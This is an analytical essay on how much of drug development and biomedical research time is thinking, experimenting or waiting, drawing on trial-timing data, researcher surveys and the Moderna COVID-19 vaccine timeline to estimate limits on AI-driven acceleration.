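Hindsight also distorts the causes. The National Academies warn that histories written backwards from a success make its development look more orderly than it was. Such histories leave out dead ends, which took up people's time and may have supplied the knowledge needed to find the successful route. Even a well-documented gap can be hard to attribute to a cause, as the history of copper wiring in computer chips shows. Engineers knew for more than 30 years that copper conducts better than the aluminium they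 were using. They also knew that copper seeps into silicon and stops transistors from working, and IBM did not find a reliable barrier until 1986. IBM demonstrated copper wiring on a manufacturing line in 1989, but an industry-wide change in transistor design then took priority, and it did not announce copper chips until 1997.

The eight years after 1989 were at least partly waiting, because IBM had put other work first. The decades before 1986 are harder to classify. If a determined team could have found the barrier in 1970, the delay was largely because the work wasn't pursued. People make similar claims about other inventions, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But copper was not yet feasible in 1970 if the barrier depended on the experience IBM gained from plating thin copper films for disk drives, starting in 1979. Aluminium also worked well enough for most of the period, so chipmakers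 had little reason to find out whether copper was feasible.

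## Trial and regulatory records: where the years of clinical development go

Human trials leave far better records than the decades of research before them. Companies register their trials with start and end dates, and the FDA publishes summaries of the drugs it approves. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development used these records to time the 377 new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved from 2008 to 2018. It measured from the date a company filed for permission to test a drug in people to the date the FDA approved it. Ken Getz, of Tufts, reported the results in *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* (2020), an article in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials.

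Drugs approved in 2014–2018 took an average of 101.5 months, or about eight and a half years, to get from the first filing to approval. Clinical development, up to the application for approval, took 89.8 of those months, and FDA review took the other 11.7. The total is close to the median of 8 years from first trial to approval in McNamee and colleagues' sample. Compared with drugs approved in 2008–2013, clinical development was 6.7 months longer and the review was 1.9 months shorter.

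### Trials and the gaps between them

The centre also measured how long individual trials took. In 2014–2018, one trial from each phase added up to 73.3 months, so 16.5 of the 89.8 months of clinical development were spent outside the trials.

| Part of the timeline, 2014–2018 | Average months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 trial | 14.8 | 15% |
| Phase 2 trial | 30.0 | 30% |
| Phase 3 trial | 28.5 | 28% |
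| Outside the trials (by subtraction) | 16.5 | 16% |
| FDA review | 11.7 | 12% |

The 16.5 months are only a rough estimate, because the subtraction assumes that every drug goes through exactly one trial per phase, one after another. If a company runs two phase 2 trials in a row, the subtraction wrongly counts the second as time outside the trials. Overlapping trials make the estimate too low. For example, a 28.5-month phase 3 trial that begins six months before phase 2 ends adds only 22.5 months to the calendar, so the time with no trial running is six months longer than the subtraction gives.

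The same subtraction for 2008–2013 leaves 15.4 months. By this method, the time between trials hardly changed, and most of the later slowdown came from longer trials.

Getz's group got a different result when it measured white space directly, as he describes in *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2021). The group timed the gap between the end of phase 2 and the start of the pivotal phase 3 trials, which are meant to support approval, for drugs in the same set that had not gone through expedited review. In 18% of these programmes the two phases overlapped, so there was no gap. In the other 82% the gap averaged 17 months. The mean rose from 12 months for drugs approved in 2008–2013 to 21.6 months for those approved in 2014–2018. Semaglutide's planned wait of two to three and a half years was longer than even the later average.

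The 21.6-month gap alone is longer than the total time the subtraction leaves for all the gaps. Part of the discrepancy arises because the second study excluded expedited drugs. Overlapping trials elsewhere in development, such as phase 2 trials that begin before phase 1 ends, could explain the rest.

A much larger estimate comes from the IQVIA Institute (2024), the research arm of IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers and sells health data. It found that white space made up 45% of new drugs' development time up to submission. The institute measured the time from the start of one phase to the start of the next, then subtracted the time from the start of a trial to its "primary completion", when researchers have collected the data on its main outcome. The rest counted as white space, including any further follow-up of patients, data cleaning and possibly a second trial in the same phase.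 The share ranged from 13% for rare cancers to 59% for infectious and cardiovascular diseases.

A year later, *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) put the intervals between trials at 17 months for 2024, down from a pandemic peak of 32 months in 2022. IQVIA put the whole path from phase 1 to approval at 9.3 years, so the intervals made up about 15% of it. Two reports from the same organisation therefore differ by a factor of three, probably more because they counted different things than because companies changed how they work.

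### What companies do between trials

Executives also gave Tufts four main reasons why the gaps were so long: slow exchanges with regulators, late decisions based on poor or incomplete information, failure to prepare for later needs such as manufacturing, and difficulty reaching agreement inside the company. One company estimated that it spent four to five months on the back-and-forth over the phase 3 protocol alone. Such protocols go through an average of seven internal reviews before they are final, according to the centre's newsletter, Tufts CSDD (2021).

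White space therefore mixes thinking, such as working out the right dose from the phase 2 results, with waiting for regulators and committees. It also includes manufacturing, which counts as experiment time because it prepares the next trial. One executive said large trials should use the version of the drug the company intends to sell, and that scaling up its production can take months or years. The interviews don't show how the 17 months divide among these activities.

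Faster reasoning could probably help most directly here. A typical phase 2 trial now produces 2.2 million data points, up from 378,000 a decade earlier, and several executives wanted AI to help interpret them. Better analysis may save more time by reducing experiment time in later trials, even if the gap itself stays the same length. One executive complained that companies routinely learn too little from their phase 2 data and then have to amend and enlarge the trials that follow.

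Some companies have almost eliminated the gap. *Accelerating Drug Development*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues, describes how Amgen took its lung cancer drug sotorasib from the first phase 1 trial to approval in about 2.8 years. The median for all drugs first approved in 2020–2024, excluding those for COVID-19, was 8.3 years. Once sotorasib seemed to work, Amgen extended the phase 1 trial directly into a larger group of patients, and it had the decisive results in about 1.2 years. The FDA provisionally accepted tumour shrinkage, seen in about 36% of patients, as sufficient evidence and finished its review in about five months. Sotorasib had a well-understood target, an easily identified group of patients with few alternatives, and an effect that doctors could see on a scan. Smith and colleagues warn that few drugs meet these conditions.

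### Inside a trial

Before a company can treat anyone in a trial, it must choose hospitals and clinics (called "sites"), agree on a contract and budget with each, and get approval from ethics committees and regulators. In 2018 Tufts research, reported in FDAnews' *Clinical Trial Startup Process Takes Longer Than 10 Years Ago*, it took 31.4 weeks on average to go from identifying sites to completing start-up. Start-up work such as contract and budget negotiations accounted for 61% of that, or about 19 weeks.

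The delay depends heavily on the institution. A 2012 Tufts study summarised in Applied Clinical Trials covered 5,296 sites in 105 phase 2 and 3 trials. At academic centres and hospitals, 12.9 months passed between the company's first visit and the first patient, compared with 7.9 months at community practices. The longest delay was between receiving a contract and signing it. Even if hospitals take on more complicated trials, that would not obviously make a contract slower to sign. *Tufts CSDD Survey Finds Study Startup Cycles Remain Inefficient for New Sites* (Hale, 2018) reports that start-up took 28% longer at new sites than at ones the company had used before, and that 11% of sites never opened.

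Getting regulators' permission to run a trial takes up less of this period than one might expect. A Tufts report on the website of the software company Oracle puts the time from submission to approval at 2.8 months, with the shortest times in North America.

It isn't clear whether the Tufts trial lengths of 14.8, 30.0 and 28.5 months include start-up. CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial Timelines is Likely to Continue* reports Tufts averages for 2014–2018 of 145 days for start-up and 854 days for running a pivotal trial. Those 854 days are 28 months, almost exactly as long as the average phase 3 trial, which suggests that start-up is additional. Three start-ups of 145 days would take 14 months and could fill most of the 16.5 months outside the trials. Start-up probably adds less than that, because companies can begin preparing one trial before the previous one ends.

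Once the sites are open, finding patients takes longer than any other part of a trial, especially in phase 3, according to data from 30 drug companies in Clarivate's *Patient enrollment continues to be a limiting factor for trial durations*. An IQVIA executive writes in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) that the median enrolment period was 16.3 months in 2025. If enrolment took that long in an average phase 3 trial of 28.5 months, about 12 months would remain for treating and observing the last patient. More than half of the trial would then count as waiting, though this calculation combines figures from two databases and compares a median with a mean.

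Companies cause some of the enrolment delay themselves. Tufts CSDD counted about 31 criteria that a patient must meet in an average protocol, and each one shrinks the pool of eligible patients. Clarivate found that companies amend 53% of protocols after a trial has begun, mostly during enrolment. They might avoid some of those changes by predicting more accurately which patients they could find.

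How long treatment and follow-up take depends largely on biology. Afterwards, staff check the data, resolve errors and "lock" the database so that analysis can begin. IQVIA says that before it reorganised this work, it needed 60 days to get from the last patient's last visit to the lock. The Tufts average was 36 days for a stage that CenterWatch labels only "last-patient-last-visit".

| Stage of a trial | Duration | Kind of time |
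|---|---|---|
| Finding sites, contracts and budgets | 31.4 weeks on average | Mostly waiting |
| Regulators' permission (overlaps with the row above) | 2.8 months | Waiting |
| Enrolling patients | Median of 16.3 months in 2025 | Waiting |
| Treating and following the last patient | About 12 months in phase 3, by subtraction | Experiment |
| Checking and locking the data | About 1 to 2 months | Thinking and waiting |

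AI could plausibly do most of the data checking, but checking is one of the shortest stages. Even if it took 60 days after each of three trials, the drug would arrive only six months sooner if AI made it instant.

### Recent changes in trial length

Drug development slowed again in 2025. The median time from the first human trial to approval rose to 10 years, after falling from a peak of about 10 years in 2022 to 9.7 in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (IQVIA, 2026). The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* reports that the intervals between trials grew by three months. Enrolment lengthened from 14.9 to 16.3 months.

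These yearly changes deserve some caution. In 2025, Roland gave figures of 9.3 years for 2024 and 15.9 months for enrolment, but IQVIA later cut the first by almost five months and the second by one. If the original enrolment figure was right, enrolment time hardly increased in 2025.

The mix of trials also affects the overall average, which can rise even when the slowest field speeds up. Cancer trials enrolled faster in 2025, but they are still slow, and they made up more of the trials that finished enrolling. Suppose cancer trials speed up from 24 months to 22, while all others stay at 12. If the cancer share rises from 30% to 50%, the average still rises from 15.6 months to 17.

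The 10-year figure is also higher than the 8.3 years that Smith and colleagues at IQVIA found for recent approvals. They followed each drug from its first trial to its first approval anywhere in the world, whereas IQVIA's annual reports count each combination of a drug and a disease as a separate programme, so they can include an old drug's later uses. Smith and colleagues also found that times varied widely within fields, with the middle half of cancer drugs taking between 5.7 and 11.8 years.

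### The stages before human testing

None of these figures includes the work of finding the drug. *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, provides the usual baseline for that. Its model of research costs allows one year to find molecules that act on a chosen target, one and a half years to turn these into a promising series, two years to optimise the best of them and one year for preclinical testing, mainly in animals. That makes five and a half years before the first human trial. The model allows another eight years for clinical phases and review, for a total of 13.5.

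These are typical durations for a model, and they exclude the time before someone has chosen a target. A slide from the University of Cambridge's *Pharma. R&D* gives an earlier estimate of six years for discovery research. The one year for preclinical testing may be too short. McKinsey's *Fast to first-in-human* describes 12 to 15 months from choosing a candidate to starting trials as a saving of 40% or more, which implies that companies usually needed 20 months or longer.

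Patent dates offer a partial check on the total. The IQVIA Institute measured the time from a drug's first patent or first human trial, whichever came earlier, to its US launch. The median was 13.3 years for drugs launched in 2023 and ranged between 11 and 16 years over the previous decade (Aitken, 2024, *Evolution of drug development*). Chemists have often found the molecule before the first patent, so a count from the choice of target would be somewhat longer.

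Much of the design-make-test work described earlier takes place in these five and a half years, which probably contain a larger share of thinking than the clinical years. Paul and colleagues' stages don't separate the time chemists spent choosing compounds from the time they spent making and testing them.

### If review took no time

If the FDA had approved every drug on the day the application arrived, the Tufts total would have fallen from 101.5 months to 89.8, a saving of 11.5% and an acceleration factor of 1.13. The saving falls to 7% if we count from the choice of a target, five and a half years earlier. It is about 3% of the median of 36 years that McNamee and colleagues found between the start of a field and approval.

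A more generous calculation also removes the 16.5 months outside the trials, treating all negotiation, manufacturing and official review as thinking. Development would then take 73.3 months, an acceleration factor of 1.38. Instant thinking could hardly speed up development from the first filing onwards by more than that, unless it also made the trials shorter or fewer.

The FDA has recently shown that it can review at least some drugs much faster. In June 2025 it announced a voucher programme for drugs that served national priorities, meant to cut review from 10–12 months to one or two. By November 2026, 22 drugs had received vouchers and 12 of those had been approved, including a higher dose of semaglutide. Several approvals came at least eight months earlier than usual, according to McGovern (2026), *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Eight months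 is about 8% of the Tufts total.

Companies with vouchers got more contact with FDA staff and could submit their applications in parts, which reviewers read as they came in. Some of the gain may therefore come from moving work to before the official start of the review. The rest suggests that an ordinary application spends much of its ten months waiting for a reviewer. The FDA may not be able to treat every drug this way, since it had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November 2026, after many staff left in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

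RAPS's *DIA*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, quotes another objection to the speed, from Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs. He called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the programme. The US health department says it is continuing, but the FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. McGovern writes that career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting.

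Expedited routes that existed before the vouchers had a similarly narrow effect. In the Tufts data for 2014–2018, drugs on these routes got through review about 45% faster than others, but their clinical phase was only 4.2 months shorter.

### Bureaucracy or statistics?

Trials take up most of the time, and Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, mainly blames institutions for how long they take. Her essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* responds to Dario Amodei's suggestion that trials of AI-designed drugs might take about one year. She argues that better drugs will make trials more likely to succeed but not much faster, because companies must still recruit patients, ship samples and satisfy regulators.

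Teslo's example of an avoidable delay is the first trial in people. In the United States, a company needs approval from an ethics board and must also apply to the FDA. In Australia, the ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator, which can still stop a trial it considers unsafe. Sites there start dosing patients about twice as fast, according to her informal interviews with industry leaders. The five-month difference between hospitals and community practices also suggests that some delay is avoidable, and it is based on firmer data.

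Even a perfectly administered trial may need to be long for statistical reasons. Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Fractures are uncommon even among people at high risk, so phase 3 trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

A standard formula shows where such numbers come from. Let p₁ be the share of patients who have a fracture without the drug and p₂ the share who have one with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, each of the two groups needs about

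n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The difference is squared, so small effects are very expensive to detect. If a hypothetical drug lowers the three-year fracture rate from 5% to 4%, the trial needs about 13,500 people in all. If it lowers the rate to 2.5%, 1,800 are enough. Watching patients for one year instead of three would make fractures about a third as common, and the trial of the weaker drug would then need about 42,000 people.

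The time it takes to enrol them depends on both statistics and administration:

months of enrolment = patients needed / (open sites × patients per site per month)

With 300 sites each enrolling three patients a month, the weaker drug's trial takes 15 months to fill and the stronger drug's takes two. Statistical requirements set the number of patients needed, while contracts, ethics approvals and eligibility rules affect how quickly they enrol. The 15 months can't be divided uniquely between these two causes, because halving the number of patients or doubling the number of sites would save the same seven and a half months. Neither change would shorten the three years for which the last patient must be followed.

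A drug with a larger effect needs fewer patients to prove it, which gives Amodei's side a better argument than Teslo allows. She is right, though, that being confident in a drug doesn't speed up its trial. It is less clear how much time smaller trials save. "Adaptive" trials, which are adjusted as early results come in, typically enrol 45% fewer patients than traditional ones, but Tufts CSDD found that they take only 86 days less to get from an approved protocol to a locked database. That is less than a tenth of the roughly 1,000 days that start-up, a pivotal trial and the closing of its data take together. Adaptive trials may be harder to organise, in which case this comparison understates the time saved by enrolling fewer patients.

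Historical trends don't settle the dispute either. The consultancy KMR Group found that phase 3 trials had become 55.4% longer per company since 2005–07, in figures published by Applied Clinical Trials. Longer treatment explained part of this, but a large increase remained after allowing for it. KMR points out that regulators and insurers were asking for more evidence of safety and benefit, which meant larger trials. Whether the time this added counts as bureaucracy or as a statistical necessity depends on whether the extra evidence was worth having.

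Good prediction alone has not kept many osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development. A rat model forecasts unusually well how a drug will affect human bone, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials in the disease succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases, but only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Teslo attributes this to the cost of the trials. If so, slow trials can also create unpursued time.

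The obvious remedy is to measure bone density, which changes sooner than fracture rates do. The effort to persuade regulators to accept it as evidence lasted 12 years. In explaining the delay, Teslo mentions trial data scattered among competing companies, little funding for work that would benefit all of them, and a slow and opaque approval process. There was a real statistical need for huge trials in this case, but getting around it depended on institutions.

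## Surveys: what researchers say about their own time

Trial records cover only projects that have reached patients. Ordinary laboratory research leaves no comparable dates, so the main way to find out where its time went is to ask the researchers. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) asked eight biomedical researchers to divide a finished project into months per task. They also modelled how far general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and agents that can handle many kinds of work, could shorten such projects. A revised version appeared in Scientific Reports in January 2026, with the same worked example and survey results.

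### Nine tasks and two ceilings

Hebenstreit and colleagues split a project into nine tasks: reviewing the literature, forming a hypothesis, designing the experiment, getting ethics approval and permits, running the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the manuscript and getting it published. They class running the experiment as physical and the other eight as cognitive.

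To estimate how much AI could speed up each class, they collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. Many were less than 3-fold, such as a 1.7-fold speedup in professional writing, and from these they estimated that current AI can double the speed of both classes. Most of the others were far higher, and from those they estimated that much more capable future systems could speed up cognitive tasks by at most 100-fold and physical tasks by at most 25-fold. The limit for physical tasks came mainly from studies of automated laboratories.

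The cognitive ceiling is based on three reports. One system wrote Wikipedia-style articles on scientific topics in 8 minutes, a job that human editors say takes them 10 to 40 hours. Another did a standard analysis of gene activity in 5 minutes instead of 10 to 12 hours. A third, called BioResearcher, went from a literature search to finished computational experiments in about 8 hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks for people.

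All three speedups average more than 100-fold, so the ceiling looks cautious, but they don't measure the same thing. BioResearcher's range of 150-fold to 300-fold counts all 168 hours in each human week, while the other two comparisons use hours of human work. With 40-hour weeks, BioResearcher's range would be 35-fold to 70-fold. Calendar hours are the right choice for forecasting when a project will finish, since software can also run at night. None of the three comparisons involved a laboratory experiment, and Hebenstreit and colleagues warn against treating such results as reductions in the length of whole projects.

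### The 36-month example

Their model is Amdahl's law with a remainder that never shrinks:

total time = compressible time / acceleration + non-compressible time

The non-compressible part is biological time, such as how long cells take to grow or a tumour takes to progress. The formula is applied to a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are non-compressible.

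At the 100-fold ceiling, the cognitive work takes 24/100 = 0.24 months. If the physical work still takes 12 months, the project lasts 12.2 months and is about 3 times as fast. Also speeding up the compressible physical work 25-fold cuts it from 9 months to 0.36. The project then takes 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months, which is 10 times as fast, and biology accounts for 3 of those months.

| Total in months | Physical work as before | Physical work 2× faster | Physical work 25× faster |
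|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as before | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2× faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100× faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

If experiments stay slow, capping the speedup of cognitive work at 10-fold instead of 100-fold lengthens the project only from 12.2 months to 14.4. The tenfold overall acceleration depends much more on the three months of biology that cannot be sped up, a figure Hebenstreit and colleagues assume rather than derive from data. If six of the twelve physical months could not be sped up, the fully accelerated project would take about 6.5 months, and the overall acceleration would fall from 10-fold to 5.6-fold. For this reason, they expect smaller gains in fields that work with whole animals.

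They also hold the number of experiments fixed, deliberately leaving out the possibility that AI replaces some with simulations or chooses them so well that a project needs fewer.

### Eight projects, task by task

The eight respondents had led or coordinated papers published between 2020 and 2025 in leading journals such as Nature and Immunity. Each estimated how long one project had taken from first idea to publication, then divided the total among the nine tasks. The projects took between 36 and 118 months, and the average of 72 was twice the length of the hypothetical project. The eight cognitive tasks took 73% of the time, close to the two thirds in the example.

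The respondents then imagined a future in which everyone involved, including ethics committees and journal editors, had extremely capable AI. For each task, they judged whether the 100-fold or 25-fold ceiling would have been plausible in their own project.

| Task | Average months | Share of project | Respondents who called the ceiling too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the literature | 2.9 | 4% | 5 of 8 |
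| Forming a hypothesis | 3.8 | 5% | 7 of 8 |
| Designing the experiment | 4.6 | 6% | 7 of 7 |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2.3 | 3% | 1 of 7 |
| Running the experiment | 19.9 | 27% | 7 of 8 |
| Analysing the data | 12.4 | 17% | 3 of 8 |
| Interpreting the results | 5.9 | 8% | 5 of 8 |
| Writing the manuscript | 7.1 | 10% | 2 of 8 |
| Publication | 13.6 | 19% | 3 of 8 |

The respondents were most doubtful about hypotheses and experiments, and least doubtful about paperwork. For ethics approval and publication, however, they were told to assume that institutions would adapt. One respondent commented that the speed of peer review and of co-authors' replies "cannot be changed". Most respondents thought a 100-fold speedup in forming hypotheses was too high, but nobody gave an alternative number, so it is unclear whether they would have accepted 50-fold or only 2-fold.

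They also rated 12 possible limits on acceleration. They disagreed widely about biological and physical time limits, which three called crucial and one called insignificant. The only limit that all eight rated as at least moderate was "scientific community assimilation". The 2025 paper's abstract and MedUni Vienna's summary of the study, *Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* (2026), both describe this as the assimilation of new tools. But the questionnaire defined it as the rate at which scientists can absorb, verify and build on a much larger volume of findings. Most of that delay would come after publication, outside the 72 months, much like the time mathematicians now need to read AI-generated proofs.

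### Queues inside the 73%

Ethics approval and publication count as cognitive because committees and reviewers read and judge. For the research team, though, both are mostly waiting.

Hebenstreit and colleagues put ethics approval at 50 to 138 days, based on Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, tracked one observational study of brain injury through the committees of 66 hospitals in 18 countries. The median was 50 days where a local committee decided and 138 where the application went through a central one. The fastest approvals, in Serbia and Romania, took one day, and the slowest, in the UK, took 535. No committee rejected the study. They all judged the same protocol, so its difficulty cannot explain the differences in approval time. *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for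 clinical trials*, which covers 150 site openings, mostly in Australia, reports a similar median of 48 days for clinical trials.

Thinking takes up an even smaller share of peer review. Huisman and Smits (2017), in *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, analysed 3,500 authors' accounts of submitting papers to journals. Accepted papers spent an average of 17 weeks with the journal, or 12 weeks in medicine, usually over two rounds of review. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that writing one review takes about six hours, based on surveys in which reviewers' average estimates ranged from 5 to 8.5 hours. Reviewers of the same paper work at the same time, so two rounds take about 12 hours, less than 2% of the 680 working hours in 17 weeks.

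The eight projects spent 13.6 months on publication, much longer than 17 weeks. Authors also take 39 days on average to revise, and Huisman and Smits found that papers rejected after review had typically waited 16 weeks for that decision. But one such rejection, 17 weeks at a second journal and one revision add up to only about nine months. Further rejections or new experiments that reviewers asked for may account for the rest.

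The supplement to the 2025 paper lists every respondent's estimates, so the tasks can be reclassified. The eight projects took 579 months, with 420 spent on cognitive tasks and 159 on physical ones. If the cognitive tasks took no time, the projects would be 579/159 = 3.6 times as fast. Ethics approval and publication make up 127 of the 420 months. Counting them as waiting leaves 293 months of thinking, or 51% of the total, and eliminating those months would make the projects only 579/286 = 2.0 times as fast.

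The gap between these limits comes from institutions. If a team's thinking took no time but humans still reviewed its work as usual, the team could work about twice as fast. It could work 3.6 times as fast only if journals and committees also let AI do their reading and then decided immediately.

Other classifications are defensible too:

| What counts as thinking | Share of elapsed time | Limit if it becomes instant |
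|---|---|---|
| Everything except running the experiment | 73% | 3.6 |
| The same, without ethics approval and publication | 51% | 2.0 |
| As in the row above, plus authors' revisions, at 31% of publication time | 56% | 2.3 |
| As in the second row, with the clock stopped at the finished manuscript | 62% | 2.7 |
| Only data analysis and writing | 27% | 1.4 |

The 31% in the third row comes from Huisman and Smits's averages for medicine, where papers spend 12 weeks with the journal and authors take 38 days to revise. The fourth row suits fields where researchers post a manuscript online as soon as they have written it, so that others can use the results before a journal accepts them. Publication comes an average of 199 days after posting, according to a study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite. The last row applies the 100-fold ceiling only to the two thinking tasks for which most respondents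 did not call it too high. If those two reach the ceiling and the other four thinking tasks double in speed, the projects become 1.6 times as fast.

These results help narrow the range left open by McNamee and colleagues' median of 36 years from the start of a field to an approved drug. If the 29 years before the first trial were an unbroken chain of projects like these eight, with thinking taking up 51% of the time, instant thinking would cut the 36 years to about 21, an acceleration factor of 1.7. The gain would be smaller if nobody was pursuing the work for part of that time, unless better thinking also led someone to take it up sooner.

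### How far to trust the months

Eight projects are too few for a reliable average. With ethics approval and publication counted as waiting, thinking took between 39% and 78% of the time, depending on the project, and the limit on acceleration ranged from 1.6 to 4.5 times. The project with the highest figures lasted three years and spent only one month on publication.

The respondents also relied on memory and answered in whole months, about work that had lasted six years on average. One noted that revisions fit into two of the categories. Respondents saw published examples of large speedups before they rated the ceilings, which may have made the ceilings seem more plausible.

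All eight projects ended in a prominent paper. Failed projects often stop before anyone writes a manuscript, so experiments probably take up a larger share of their time. Successful projects can also lose time to the wrong experiments. One respondent reported that a team had spent 12 months trying to optimise the wrong thing, and the survey counts that year as experiment time, although better judgement might have avoided it. The respondent doubted that an AI with merely human-level intellect would have helped, and noted that a robotic laboratory running around the clock could waste money on such a mistake even faster.

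The questionnaire may also have inflated the share of thinking. Respondents had to give the team's "primary focus time" on each of nine tasks, and the answers had to add up to the project's full length. The questionnaire had no category for waiting for deliveries, contracts or money, so respondents had to count any such months as part of another task. These waits can be long. *Challenges in the Implementation of the NeoOBS Study* describes an observational study of serious infections in newborns at 19 sites in 11 countries. Research approvals took an average of 3.5 months per site, and contracts took 4.4. Opening all the sites took about 18 of the study's 30 months.

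Overlapping work causes a similar problem. If someone drafts the manuscript while the last experiments are running, the drafting doesn't lengthen the project. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores both parallel work and idle periods, and they expect the two errors to partly cancel out. That may be true of a project's total length, but both errors could inflate the share of thinking, because respondents may have counted idle or overlapping months as analysis or writing.

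### Hours worked

Surveys of how scientists spend their working week have far more respondents, but they measure hours worked, not elapsed time. For its *2012 FDP Faculty Workload Survey*, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of federal agencies and research institutions, surveyed the lead researchers on US government grants. More than 13,000 responded, a rate of 26%. On average, they spent 42% of their research time on federally funded projects meeting requirements instead of doing active research, according to science policy writer Stuart Buck, who quotes the survey. Grant applications took the most time of any administrative task, at 15.4% of the total, according to Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators’ time taken up by grant writing*. Slides from the National Academies show that the share spent on requirements had risen to 44.3% by 2018, or about 12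 hours a week.

The researchers estimated that better administrative support could cut their paperwork by a quarter, which would raise their time for active research from 58% to about 68%. The extra time would shorten a project only if the project was waiting on the lead researcher, and in many laboratories students and junior staff run the experiments. For the same reason, removing all the paperwork would not necessarily make projects nearly twice as fast.

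Working hours affect elapsed time when a task has to wait for one person. Iowa State University's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019) found that tenured and tenure-track faculty worked 54.8 hours a week, including 21.6 on research and creative work. At that rate, a 216-hour analysis that only one faculty member can do would take her ten weeks, even if she did no other research. If she could spend her whole working week on it, she would finish in about four.

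The survey of eight projects would probably count all ten weeks as data analysis. For about six of those weeks, though, the work is waiting until the researcher has time for it. An AI that worked on nothing else could save that time without reasoning any faster than she does. Some of the 51% is therefore waiting by a strict definition, but AI could still remove it.

Neither kind of survey measures the wait for a grant, which Blekhman put at 12 to 18 months. Once the application is in, the wait takes almost no hours from anyone's week, and none of the nine tasks covers it.

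## Emergencies: what happened when the waiting was cut

Emergencies give some idea of how fast research would go without the waits. Surveys can't show this, because they only record how long researchers think they waited. When a new disease is spreading or a child is dying, funders and regulators may remove queues and funding gaps and let one step start before the previous one has finished, while the scientific problem stays just as hard.

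### The vaccine's 342 days

The American company Moderna developed its COVID-19 vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Human cells follow these instructions to make the "spike" protein that the virus uses to enter cells, and the immune system learns to recognise the spike.

Chinese scientists finished sequencing the virus on 5 January 2020 but did not report the sequence until 12 January, according to the think tank ITIF (2021). Moderna (2020) dates the release to 11 January. Moderna and the NIH settled the vaccine's design on 13 January, so designing the vaccine took less time than releasing the sequence. The time in the table runs from 11 January to the US authorisation on 18 December.

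| Period in 2020 | Days | What happened | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January | 2 | Designing the vaccine | Thinking |
| 13 January to 7 February | 25 | Making the first batch for human use | Experiment |
| 7 to 24 February | 17 | Testing the batch | Experiment |
| 24 February to 16 March | 21 | Delivery, FDA permission and preparations for the first volunteer | Mostly waiting |
| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Phase 1 and 2 trials, until phase 3 began | Experiment |
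| 27 July to 30 November | 126 | Phase 3 trial and application | Experiment, with some waiting and thinking |
| 30 November to 18 December | 18 | FDA review | Waiting |

Moderna's often-quoted 63 days run from the finished design to the first volunteer. Design took 0.6% of the 342 days, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days.

Faster analysis and review at the end of the process would have saved more time than faster design, though still not much. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) explains that the agency wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up after the second dose, because side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks and because it wanted some assurance that protection would last. The trial had met this condition by 21 November. If analysis and review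 had then taken no time, authorisation could have come 27 days earlier. Eliminating the two days of design as well would have saved 29 of the 342 days, an acceleration factor of 1.09.

The 117 days from the start of phase 3 to 21 November consisted of about four weeks to enrol half of the participants, four weeks between their two doses, and two months of follow-up. The trial had about 30,000 participants at 99 sites, so sites enrolled an average of more than five people a day in the first month. Ordinary trials enrol much more slowly, over a median of 16.3 months. Moderna needed healthy adults, who were easy to find and had a strong reason to volunteer. Approving the vaccine much sooner, as Amodei thinks possible, would have required less follow-up or an earlier start to the trial.

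### Starting the clock earlier

The design took two days because earlier research had already settled most of it. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes what the NIH and Moderna researchers already knew. The spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the shape from before fusion. Working on MERS, a related coronavirus disease, the researchers had found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids with proline held it in that shape. The same replacement worked for the original SARS virus and for a coronavirus that causes colds. An mRNA vaccine with the stabilised MERS spike had also protected mice from a lethal dose of the MERS virus.

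In January 2020, within 24 hours of receiving the new virus's sequence, the researchers used a computer to make the same two replacements in its spike, at positions 986 and 987. They did no new experiments to check the choice. Vaccine production began within five days of the sequence's release. The researchers could skip months of trial and error because they had already done that work on MERS.

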